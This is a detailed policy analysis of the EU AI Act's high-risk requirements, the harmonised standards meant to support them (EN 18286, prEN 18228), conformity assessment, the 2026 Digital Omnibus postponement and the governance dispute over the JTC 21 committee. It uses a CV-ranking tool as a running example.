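# High-risk requirements in the EU AI Act: legal goals, technical standards and conformity assessment

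## How EU product law divides rules between legislation and technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems alone, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs as examples of high-risk systems.

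For high-risk AI systems, the EU used the New Legislative Framework (NLF), a common model for product law that it already applied to toys and medical devices. Legislation states in general terms what the product must achieve, and private standards bodies write the technical detail. The provider then shows before sale that the system conforms. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

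In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. These now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates. The amendment kept the basic division of rules between the Act and the standards that support it, so how much a provider must do, and how much it may decide for itself, depends on both.

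### Three kinds of rule

Rules on milk safety can be prescriptive, goal-based or process-based. A prescriptive rule states the required act, such as heating milk to a set temperature for a set time. A goal-based rule states the required result, such as a maximum number of bacteria in milk on sale, and leaves the means to the dairy. A process-based rule requires a management process without fixing the result. For example, it may require the dairy to work out where its milk could become contaminated, decide how to control each of those points and keep records.

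*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) bases this distinction on whether a regulator intervenes when a firm plans, acts or produces outputs. Process-based rules ("management-based" in the paper) apply to planning, prescriptive rules ("technology-based") to actions, and goal-based rules ("performance-based") to outputs.

One of their cases is Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food-safety regime that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry processors in 1996. The older inspection method was poor at detecting microbes because it relied largely on looking at and smelling carcasses. Under HACCP, each firm must identify the hazards at every stage of production, pick the points where it can remove or reduce them, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit. Inspectors can review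 the plan and the records, but they do not approve the plan in advance.

Coglianese and Lazer concluded that process-based rules can work well where firms differ a lot from one another and regulators have trouble measuring results. The drawback is that it can be unclear what counts as good management. Actual laws also combine process rules with rules about results. For example, a meat plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the HACCP rules even if its plan is impeccable.

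Goal-based rules vary widely in how precisely they define compliance. A laboratory test can largely settle whether milk meets a bacteria limit, but whether milk is "safe" is almost entirely open to dispute until someone defines the term and specifies how to test for it. In EU product law, a standards committee usually does this.

### How the EU came to its model

The European Community first tried to put the technical detail into legislation, one product at a time, with identical requirements for every member state, but this was slow. In the Council of the EU's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), national ministers agreed that legislation would instead contain only the "essential requirements" of safety, or of other public interests, that a product must meet to circulate freely. Standards bodies would write the technical specifications, which would remain voluntary.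 National authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements, but a manufacturer that did not follow the standards would have to prove that its product met the requirements.

The New Approach moved legislation away from prescriptive rules. SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, a guide from a European standardisation project in China, states that essential requirements should preferably set goals, in the form of performance or functional requirements.

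The ministers insisted that essential requirements be "worded precisely enough" to create enforceable obligations, and that certification bodies be able to certify products against them immediately, even without a standard. The 1985 model thus assumes that the law can work on its own and that standards are a convenience. This matters for AI because if the legal wording is too loose for anyone to certify against with confidence, standards become closer to a necessity, whatever their formal status.

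Later legislation added rules and controls to support this idea, as Ho-Dac (2023) describes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2008 the EU adopted the acts that gave the NLF its name: Regulation 765/2008 on accreditation and market surveillance, and Decision 768/2008, a common template for product laws. They tightened control by independent assessors before a product is sold and by public authorities afterwards. Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation then governed how the Commission requests and evaluates standards and handles objections to them.

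### From legal requirement to CE marking

The AI Act's essential requirements are mainly in Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters from risk management to cybersecurity. To turn such requirements into technical specifications, the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrotechnical matters) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The request identifies the legal provisions that need support, sets target dates and indicates the type of document expected (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The Commission sent the AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

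Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. In their drafts, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex maps each clause of the standard to the legal provision it supports. Any stakeholder can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the final text. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers without a vote. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission counted seven such officials in JTC 21 and stressed that none of them drafts standards.

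The Commission exercises its own power at the end, when it decides whether the finished standard should have legal effect. For AI, it has chosen to review standards with its own staff rather than outside consultants. Under its general checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a simple product such as a kettle, but it fits less well with the AI Act, which requires organisations to carry out risk management and quality management.

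If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation. Citation makes the standard a harmonised standard that brings a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until then, companies may find the standard useful, but it does not bring this presumption, even if JTC 21 has finished it and the national bodies have approved it.

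The provider still has to carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. For some systems, the provider carries out the assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control. Others require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The provider then affixes the CE marking, which is its own declaration that the product conforms, not an official approval.

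Public authorities mostly check products after they reach the market. In 1985, the ministers barred member states, as a general rule, from controlling products before that point, and accepted that authorities would therefore need to make spot checks afterwards. National market surveillance authorities do this work today.

### What the presumption is worth

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. The provider must still comply with the law itself, and an authority with good evidence can rebut the presumption. Under the 1985 scheme, a member state could withdraw a dangerous product even if its papers were in order, but had to tell the Commission whether the manufacturer had misapplied the standard or the standard itself was at fault. Member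 states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Article 40 of the Act also limits the presumption, granting it only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*). A provider that follows a cited standard on logging gets no presumption that it meets the accuracy requirements. The mapping annex shows which requirements a standard covers, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

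Standards are voluntary. A provider may choose its own methods, perhaps because no standard exists or because its technology is too new to fit one, but it must then prove conformity another way. In 1985 the ministers wanted an independent body to attest to the conformity of such products. The AI Act does not generally require this, but the provider's quality management system must set out how the provider will meet the requirements. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may also adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*.

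According to Bisconti and Galisai, the Act requires certain outcomes and processes but does not prescribe how to design a system. They argue that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove adequacy, and every assessor would have to judge the evidence with little to compare it to. A large company with a legal department can manage that, but a small one may find that using standards is voluntary mostly in theory. The argument is plausible, but their white paper reasons from the structure of the law and offers no data on what providers do.

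Some critics object in principle to the weight that standards carry. As Ho-Dac recounts the objection, private and non-binding texts acquire something like the force of law without democratic debate, and the Official Journal publishes only their references, not their content. The EU's Court of Justice has partly addressed these concerns. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue. The European Commission reads the 2024 judgment narrowly. In its view, the right of access begins only when a standard is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes stay closed and the public learns most about a standard only after its content has been decided.

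### How the AI Act fits in

A system can become high-risk by two routes, both in Article 6. The product route covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, if the product must undergo third-party assessment. Medical devices are an example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

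Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, the AI Act applies alongside the sector's own law, although the Commission may limit particular duties where that law already protects people at least as well. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which are regulated mainly through the sector's law. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in 2026, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

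The use route covers systems put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and access to credit. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document that judgement and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

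Like all NLF law, the Act combines public legislation with privately written standards. It also combines product safety with fundamental rights. Ho-Dac calls the reference to fundamental rights unprecedented in NLF legislation, which had previously dealt with interests such as health and safety. Some participants in the debate she describes think legislators and courts should deal with rights, not engineers' committees. Ho-Dac, a law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards commission, disagrees, arguing that if a system's main danger is to rights, a standard for reducing its risks cannot ignore them. She was writing about the draft Act, but the adopted text supports her view, since under Article 41 one ground for common specifications is that the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

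A standards committee may not be able to write a good test for every legal requirement. A laboratory can check whether a kettle catches fire when it runs dry, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that bias depends on context and needs to be tested by scenario, and that no single score is enough to assess it.

A tool that ranks job applicants shows the difficulty. The software compares CVs with a job description, scores each candidate and gives recruiters a shortlist, such as a top five. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies such a tool as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Software that only schedules the interviews is exempt. The danger is that the ranking tool might push women or disabled candidates down the list in a way that no single ranking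 would reveal.

Before selling the tool, its provider must show that it meets Articles 8 to 15. The provider can follow cited standards, in which case the tool is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover, or it can assemble its own evidence. The provider then affixes the CE marking based on its own assessment. A market surveillance authority may later examine the tool and find that it does not comply.

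## What the text of Articles 8 to 15 fixes and what it leaves open

Articles 8 to 15 specify in detail what a provider must document, but they set no maximum error rate, minimum sample size or test method. Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) requires a high-risk system to comply with Articles 9 to 15, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. A provider may therefore have to do more to comply as technology improves, even if the text stays the same. The main provisions, as amended in 2026, divide as follows.

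| Provision | What it requires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8(1) | Compliance with Articles 9 to 15 in light of the state of the art | Goal-based |
| 9(2) | A continuous cycle of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks | Process-based |
| 9(5) | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Goal-based |
| 9(8) | Tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Process-based |
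| 10(2) | Data governance practices on eight listed matters | Process-based |
| 10(3) | Data that are "sufficiently representative" | Goal-based |
| 11(1) and Annex IV | Technical documentation with listed contents | Prescriptive |
| 12(1) | Automatic logging of events | Prescriptive |
| 12(2) | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Goal-based |
| 12(3) | Minimum log contents for remote biometric identification | Prescriptive |
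| 13(1) | Operation that is "sufficiently transparent" | Goal-based |
| 13(3) | Instructions for use with listed contents | Prescriptive |
| 14(1) | A system that people can "effectively" oversee | Goal-based |
| 14(5) | Confirmation by two people of a remote biometric identification | Prescriptive |
| 15(1) | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Goal-based |
| 15(3) | A declaration of accuracy levels and metrics | Prescriptive |

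### Specific rules and open goals

Most of the prescriptive rules concern paperwork. Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous, the computing resources it needs and its maintenance. Annex IV does the same for the technical documentation, the file that authorities and notified bodies use to assess the system. An inspector can check the documents against these lists item by item, but some items require judgement. For example, the instructions must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

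The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. These are the most specific requirements in Articles 8 to 15. However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border forces are among the most likely users.

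The process-based rules resemble the HACCP regime for meat plants, in which each firm sets its own limits. The risk management cycle in the European Commission's *Article 9* has four steps. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, considers what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and adopts measures to address the risks. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This stops a provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but not from choosing a low one at the start. The eight matters concerning data in the European Commission's *Article 10* include where the data came from, how the provider cleaned and labelled them, what they are supposed to measure and which biases they might contain.

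Compliance with the open goals is harder to check. Article 15 leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks whose development the Commission must only "encourage". Within robustness, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes a model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs from its ability to cope when the data change for other reasons, for instance because a hospital has bought a new X-ray machine that produces different-looking images. A provider could test thoroughly for one and neglect the other.

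Compliance may be even harder to assess for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that standards and quality thresholds could settle whether documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy are adequate, but that traditional compliance tests cannot easily settle whether oversight is effective. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure, which an inspector can test. It also requires the provider to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Whether they do so depends on the overseers and their working conditions as well as on the software.

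### What the provider of a CV-ranking tool must do and decide

Some tasks of the applicant-ranking tool's provider do not depend on its judgement. It must run the risk management cycle, examine its data for bias, test the tool before selling it, build in automatic logging, and write the technical documentation and the instructions. It must consider whether the tool is likely to harm applicants under 18, who might be seeking apprenticeships or weekend jobs. Recruiters must be able to disregard or reverse a ranking. The special rules on remote biometric identification do not apply to this tool.

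The provider must then make several decisions itself. For example, if the tool misses one suitable candidate in five, Article 15 does not determine whether that level of accuracy is appropriate. The provider could compare the tool with human recruiters, rival products or the best published results, and might get a different answer each time.

The provider must also decide whom the data should represent. If it chooses past applicants to its customers, the data may include few women for a trade that few women have entered. Representing everyone qualified for the job may require data that no customer holds. Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the place and setting of use, so a provider that trained its tool on German CVs has to consider whether the tool is fit for sale in Portugal. The provider must then decide how large a gap between groups it will accept, and whether it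 is "appropriate" to disclose that gap in the instructions.

### Bias in the data and bias in the results

The gap between groups is especially difficult to judge because it can be measured in many ways. Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated* that some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for similar jobs, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are suitable. The tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones in both groups. It therefore shortlists 45 people from group A (40 suitable and 5 unsuitable) but only 24 from group B (16 suitable and 8 unsuitable).

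The tool's error rates are the same for both groups, but it shortlists 45% of applicants from group A and 24% from group B. Of those shortlisted, 89% from group A are suitable, compared with 67% from group B. As long as the share of suitable applicants differs between the groups, no adjustment to the tool can equalise all three measures at once. The Act does not prescribe a metric, and Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric makes its system look fair.

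Meding also finds that the Act does not define "bias", and that its explicit duties on bias cover only part of the problem. Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination of the training, validation and testing data for bias. Only Article 15(4) directly addresses biased outputs, and it covers only systems that continue to learn after sale and whose outputs may influence their later inputs. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an online guide for people who build AI systems, gives the example of a biased hiring tool that lowers the chances of applicants from one group. Its outputs then serve as training data, and the bias grows. If the tool does not keep learning, the Article 15(4) rule does not apply, however skewed the tool's rankings are. The wording leaves unclear whether a tool "continues to learn" if its provider retrains it once a year and ships a new version.

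How much this matters depends on how authorities interpret Article 9. Its risk management duty covers fundamental rights, and Meding accepts that this indirectly requires providers to look for discrimination. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider that examined its data but never checked who ended up at the bottom of the ranking would therefore probably break the Act. But because the duty is general, the provider could dispute what it required.

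Meding expects traditional non-discrimination law to still apply to an AI system's outputs. That law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. These rules may help a rejected applicant, but they do not give the provider a threshold to meet before selling the system.

The Act sets more exact rules for the sensitive data that a provider may need for these checks for bias, such as health data that reveal a disability. The European Union moved these rules from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a in 2026. A provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

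### How much risk reduction is enough

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what measure. The provider has to judge this first. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not sell the system, as VDE, a German electrical engineering association, explains in its summary of the risk management process.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined this question before the EU had settled the text. The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. They considered this unworkable if interpreted narrowly, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. Safeguards can also make a system less useful, just as a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent accidents but make driving impractical.

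Their main evidence came from medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that allowed manufacturers to take costs into account. The later European version ruled out any "room for economic considerations". The industry group for notified bodies then reported uncertainty about how far manufacturers had to reduce risk before selling a product. One trade publication advised putting any analysis of economic impact in a separate document, which would make assessors less likely to see that a firm was still weighing costs.

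Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a reasonableness test like the one courts use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and the resulting loss of usefulness. Under a demanding version of this test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a firm may generally omit a precaution only when the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

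The paper acknowledges a strong objection to a reasonableness standard. Judging what is reasonable involves political decisions about rights, and companies with an interest in lower costs would make them. A strict rule at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness. The paper replies that "as far as possible" requires the same kind of judgement, because risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and in practice standards bodies and industry custom would decide where. It argues that regulators and affected groups should have a say instead.

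The adopted Article 9 includes only some of the changes that the Parliament and the Council proposed. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", which was the Parliament's phrase, and Article 9(3) covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, which was the Council's idea. The Parliament also proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, but Article 9 contains neither element. It also lacks medical device law's express reference to the balance of benefit and risk.

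Suppose the CV-ranking provider could halve the gap between groups by spending €2 million on better data. This is technically feasible, so Article 9(5) taken alone seems to require it, but the provider could argue under Article 9(3) that the expense is unreasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if read together with such references to reasonableness. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, which covers the adopted Act, proposes a framework connecting acceptable residual risk to proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

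Read literally, Article 9(3) also excludes from Article 9 any risk that neither design nor information could reasonably reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason to keep a system off the market. A court might well reject that reading.

### Too vague and too heavy

Meding's analysis of bias and Fraser and Bello y Villarino's analysis of acceptable risk suggest that the text is too vague for a provider to know when it has done enough to comply. The usual defence is that no single error rate could suit both a surgical robot and a CV-ranking tool, so the detail belongs in standards and in Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. This is convincing for technical questions such as how to measure accuracy, but weaker for value judgements such as the acceptable gap between groups, because a standards committee has no obvious right to make them.

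The opposite complaint is that the Act is too detailed and creates too much paperwork. The EU partly conceded this in the preamble to the Omnibus, which describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected. But the EU also argues there that the requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, without duplicating other product laws, and that firms can build the extra work into their existing risk and quality management systems. This helps a maker of medical devices more than a start-up selling CV software, which may have no such systems.

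Some of the paperwork comes from the vagueness of the articles, because without a standard a provider has to justify its own thresholds in writing. The preamble attributes the unexpected burden to late standards and late national arrangements, not to the length of Annex IV. A complete file doesn't guarantee that the thresholds are good, since a provider could fill in every item in Annex IV for a tool whose pass mark was far too low.

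### How the 2026 amendments moved the balance

The Omnibus amended only two of Articles 8 to 15, namely Articles 10 and 11. It mostly lightened the specific duties or moved them elsewhere, and it did not define "acceptable", "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate".

Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may now present their technical documentation in simplified form, using a Commission form that notified bodies must accept, but they must still cover the elements in Annex IV. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan, which describes how a provider will track its system after sale. Every provider still needs a plan, but the template that the Commission must publish by September 2027 will be voluntary. According to the preamble, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own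 organisation.

The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a sector's own law already has matching ones. The Commission must set out the cases by August 2027 in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It will have to decide whether two laws give equivalent protection when one or both may state their goals without numbers. These limits will not apply to the CV-ranking tool, because it is high-risk through its use.

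Machinery makers will face similar requirements in a different law. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting those of the AI Act and applying by August 2028. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission will choose the wording, which could turn out more specific than the original or less so. (The Omnibus also amended Articles 42 and 43, which concern how providers demonstrate conformity.)

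Together, these changes make the articles less prescriptive but keep their open goals, so more depends on the judgement of providers, standards bodies and the Commission. The wording of the Act cannot show how they will use that freedom, or how strictly national authorities will check compliance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has begun to set out its own interpretation. Its *Human oversight guideline* devotes more than thirty pages to Article 14, and its *Records guide* has a separate section on logs for remote biometric identification. Authorities elsewhere may read the same articles differently. The medical device case suggests that strict wording can change what firms document more than how they make decisions.

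## What the writing of the standards has shown so far

The standards that should fill the gaps in Articles 8 to 15 are more than a year late. By late October 2026, JTC 21 had completed only one of them, on quality management, and it covers almost nothing in these articles. A draft on risk management deals directly with Article 9 but lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Two requests and two missed deadlines

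The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Request M/593 set a deadline of April 2025 and, according to the recitals of the Commission's updated request, addressed the technical areas that the proposal covered. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, so JTC 21 had nine months before that deadline to fit its drafts to the adopted wording.

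In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The main problems were in the basic design of the standards. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that they concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

JTC 21 missed the original deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request, now numbered M/613, and extended the deadline to August. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the committee missed that deadline too. Two more months were probably not enough to finish the drafts, given the state they were in.

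In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, but if the result was positive, the national standards bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

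CEN and CENELEC also explained that when a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that finds a gap in a draft could therefore see the standard published with the gap still in it, and would have to rely on the Commission to refuse citation. The two bodies anticipated such worries and stressed that the measure is temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

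The risk management draft, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), reached the enquiry stage with a text dated May 2026. It relies on another draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and had no publication year yet. On 21 October 2026, ten weeks before CEN and CENELEC's own target date, the Parliament's timeline still listed every standard except the one on quality management as under development.

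### The first cited standard

The exception is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 has a narrow legal effect, although CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything". Annex ZA, which maps the standard to the Act, lists two provisions. Article 17(1) requires providers to have a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) requires them to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the requirements on risk management, data, transparency, human oversight or accuracy.

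The public enquiry draft, which accompanies the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on a compliance strategy, staff competence, verification, data management, suppliers, changes to the system and serious incidents. An "informative" annex gives guidance on how to consult affected people about fundamental rights but sets no requirements. The standard helps the provider of the CV-ranking tool show that it has an orderly way of testing the tool and correcting faults. But it creates no presumption that the ranking is accurate enough or that the provider's data represent the right people.

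In CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, still welcomes the standard for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That is a fair description of a process-based rule, because an assessor can check whether a process exists more easily than whether a product is good. The Commission cited the standard even though its own checklist favours requirements for products over requirements for companies.

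### A risk standard without a risk level

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or how. The draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) assigns that judgment to the provider. Its scope clause requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft still adds a good deal to the Act. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The provider's management needs a policy for setting risk criteria. The provider must then identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them in a fixed order of priority, and evaluate the remaining risks, first individually and then together. Separate clauses cover test plans, testing in real-world conditions and the information that the provider collects after sale.

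The definition of "state of the art" is also useful, since Article 8 makes compliance depend on it. The draft defines it as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. A provider would therefore not have to adopt the best new method for reducing bias within a month of its publication, but it could not justify using a method that the field had abandoned.

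Suppose two companies sell CV-ranking tools. One decides that the shortlisting rate for suitable women must be at least 95% of the rate for suitable men, and the other requires only 80%. Both set their criteria in advance, support them with evidence, run the tests and pass. The draft gives no figure that an assessor could use to decide which company is right. Its clauses on how to set criteria may rule out an indefensible choice, and an annex gives guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is also informative.

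If the Commission cites the standard in this form, the presumption of conformity with Article 9 will rest partly on a threshold that the provider chose. The Act's open wording is usually defended on the ground that the detail belongs in standards, but this standard would specify only the method and not the level of protection. This is not a drafting oversight, since the committee takes some of its definitions from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer set the level. Medical devices do, however, have other standards for particular products, which can contain numerical limits.

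The same could happen for AI. According to the draft, other standards or laws may require specific methods for particular systems, and the unfinished standards may contain more exact tests. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also asks the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. Those standards are supposed to build on cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet. They would not help the CV-ranking tool, because no such product law covers it.

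### Why the work is late

Part of the explanation is that there was little to copy. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, could support Article 17, but concluded that the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and that their management systems have different objectives. To meet the Act's needs, the draft standard on risk management instead deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly not meant for managing risks to an organisation itself.

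The number of participants also slows the work, because European standards depend on consensus. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation yet in European AI standardisation, but few people have both the time and the skills to draft. A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of expertise in standardisation. Companies can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for years.

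The October 2025 measures suggest that the standards bodies considered slow drafting the most urgent of these causes. A small drafting group means fewer people have to agree on each sentence, but it does not add experts or make bias easier to measure. If slow drafting was the main problem, the remaining standards should now arrive fairly quickly. But if the experts disagree about what counts as safe or fair enough, a smaller group can finish sooner mainly by leaving that question open, as prEN 18228 does.

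### How late standards moved the law

The rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. (ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads JTC 21's work on inclusiveness.)

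The practical argument for the link was that providers would not have to meet open-ended requirements before they had the means to show compliance. But a movable date makes it hard for companies to plan and for authorities to prepare, and it would have let the pace of a private committee influence when public law takes effect. A company that disliked the rules would also have had less reason to help finish the standards.

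The adopted regulation instead applies the high-risk rules from fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. People rejected by a CV-ranking tool must wait sixteen months longer for these rules to protect them.

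Fixed dates solve the planning problem, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, seven months before the first of those dates. A draft that enters enquiry only at the end of 2026 would have almost no margin.

The postponement also casts doubt on the 1985 assumption that the law can work without standards. If that were true of Articles 8 to 15, late standards would be inconvenient but no reason to delay the law. Yet the EU treated their absence as a serious obstacle. National arrangements were late too, so the missing standards may not be the only reason for the delay.

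### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law under *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), so the process of writing them must meet the same requirements for openness and accountability as lawmaking. It said that "a few large companies" dominate the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working papers to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

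The Commission replied that companies are the main users of the standards and have technical knowledge needed for the work. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude any company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, since publishing them would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued against disclosure on the grounds that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

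The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. A questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. This is only partial evidence against the charge of industry dominance, because a head count does not measure who drafts the text and "independents" is a broad label. Outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results, and its membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official figures.

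Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes. The EU funds part of this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, not only AI. The committee is therefore open to other interests, but the organisation leading work on the most important drafts represents businesses that would bear the cost of strict rules.

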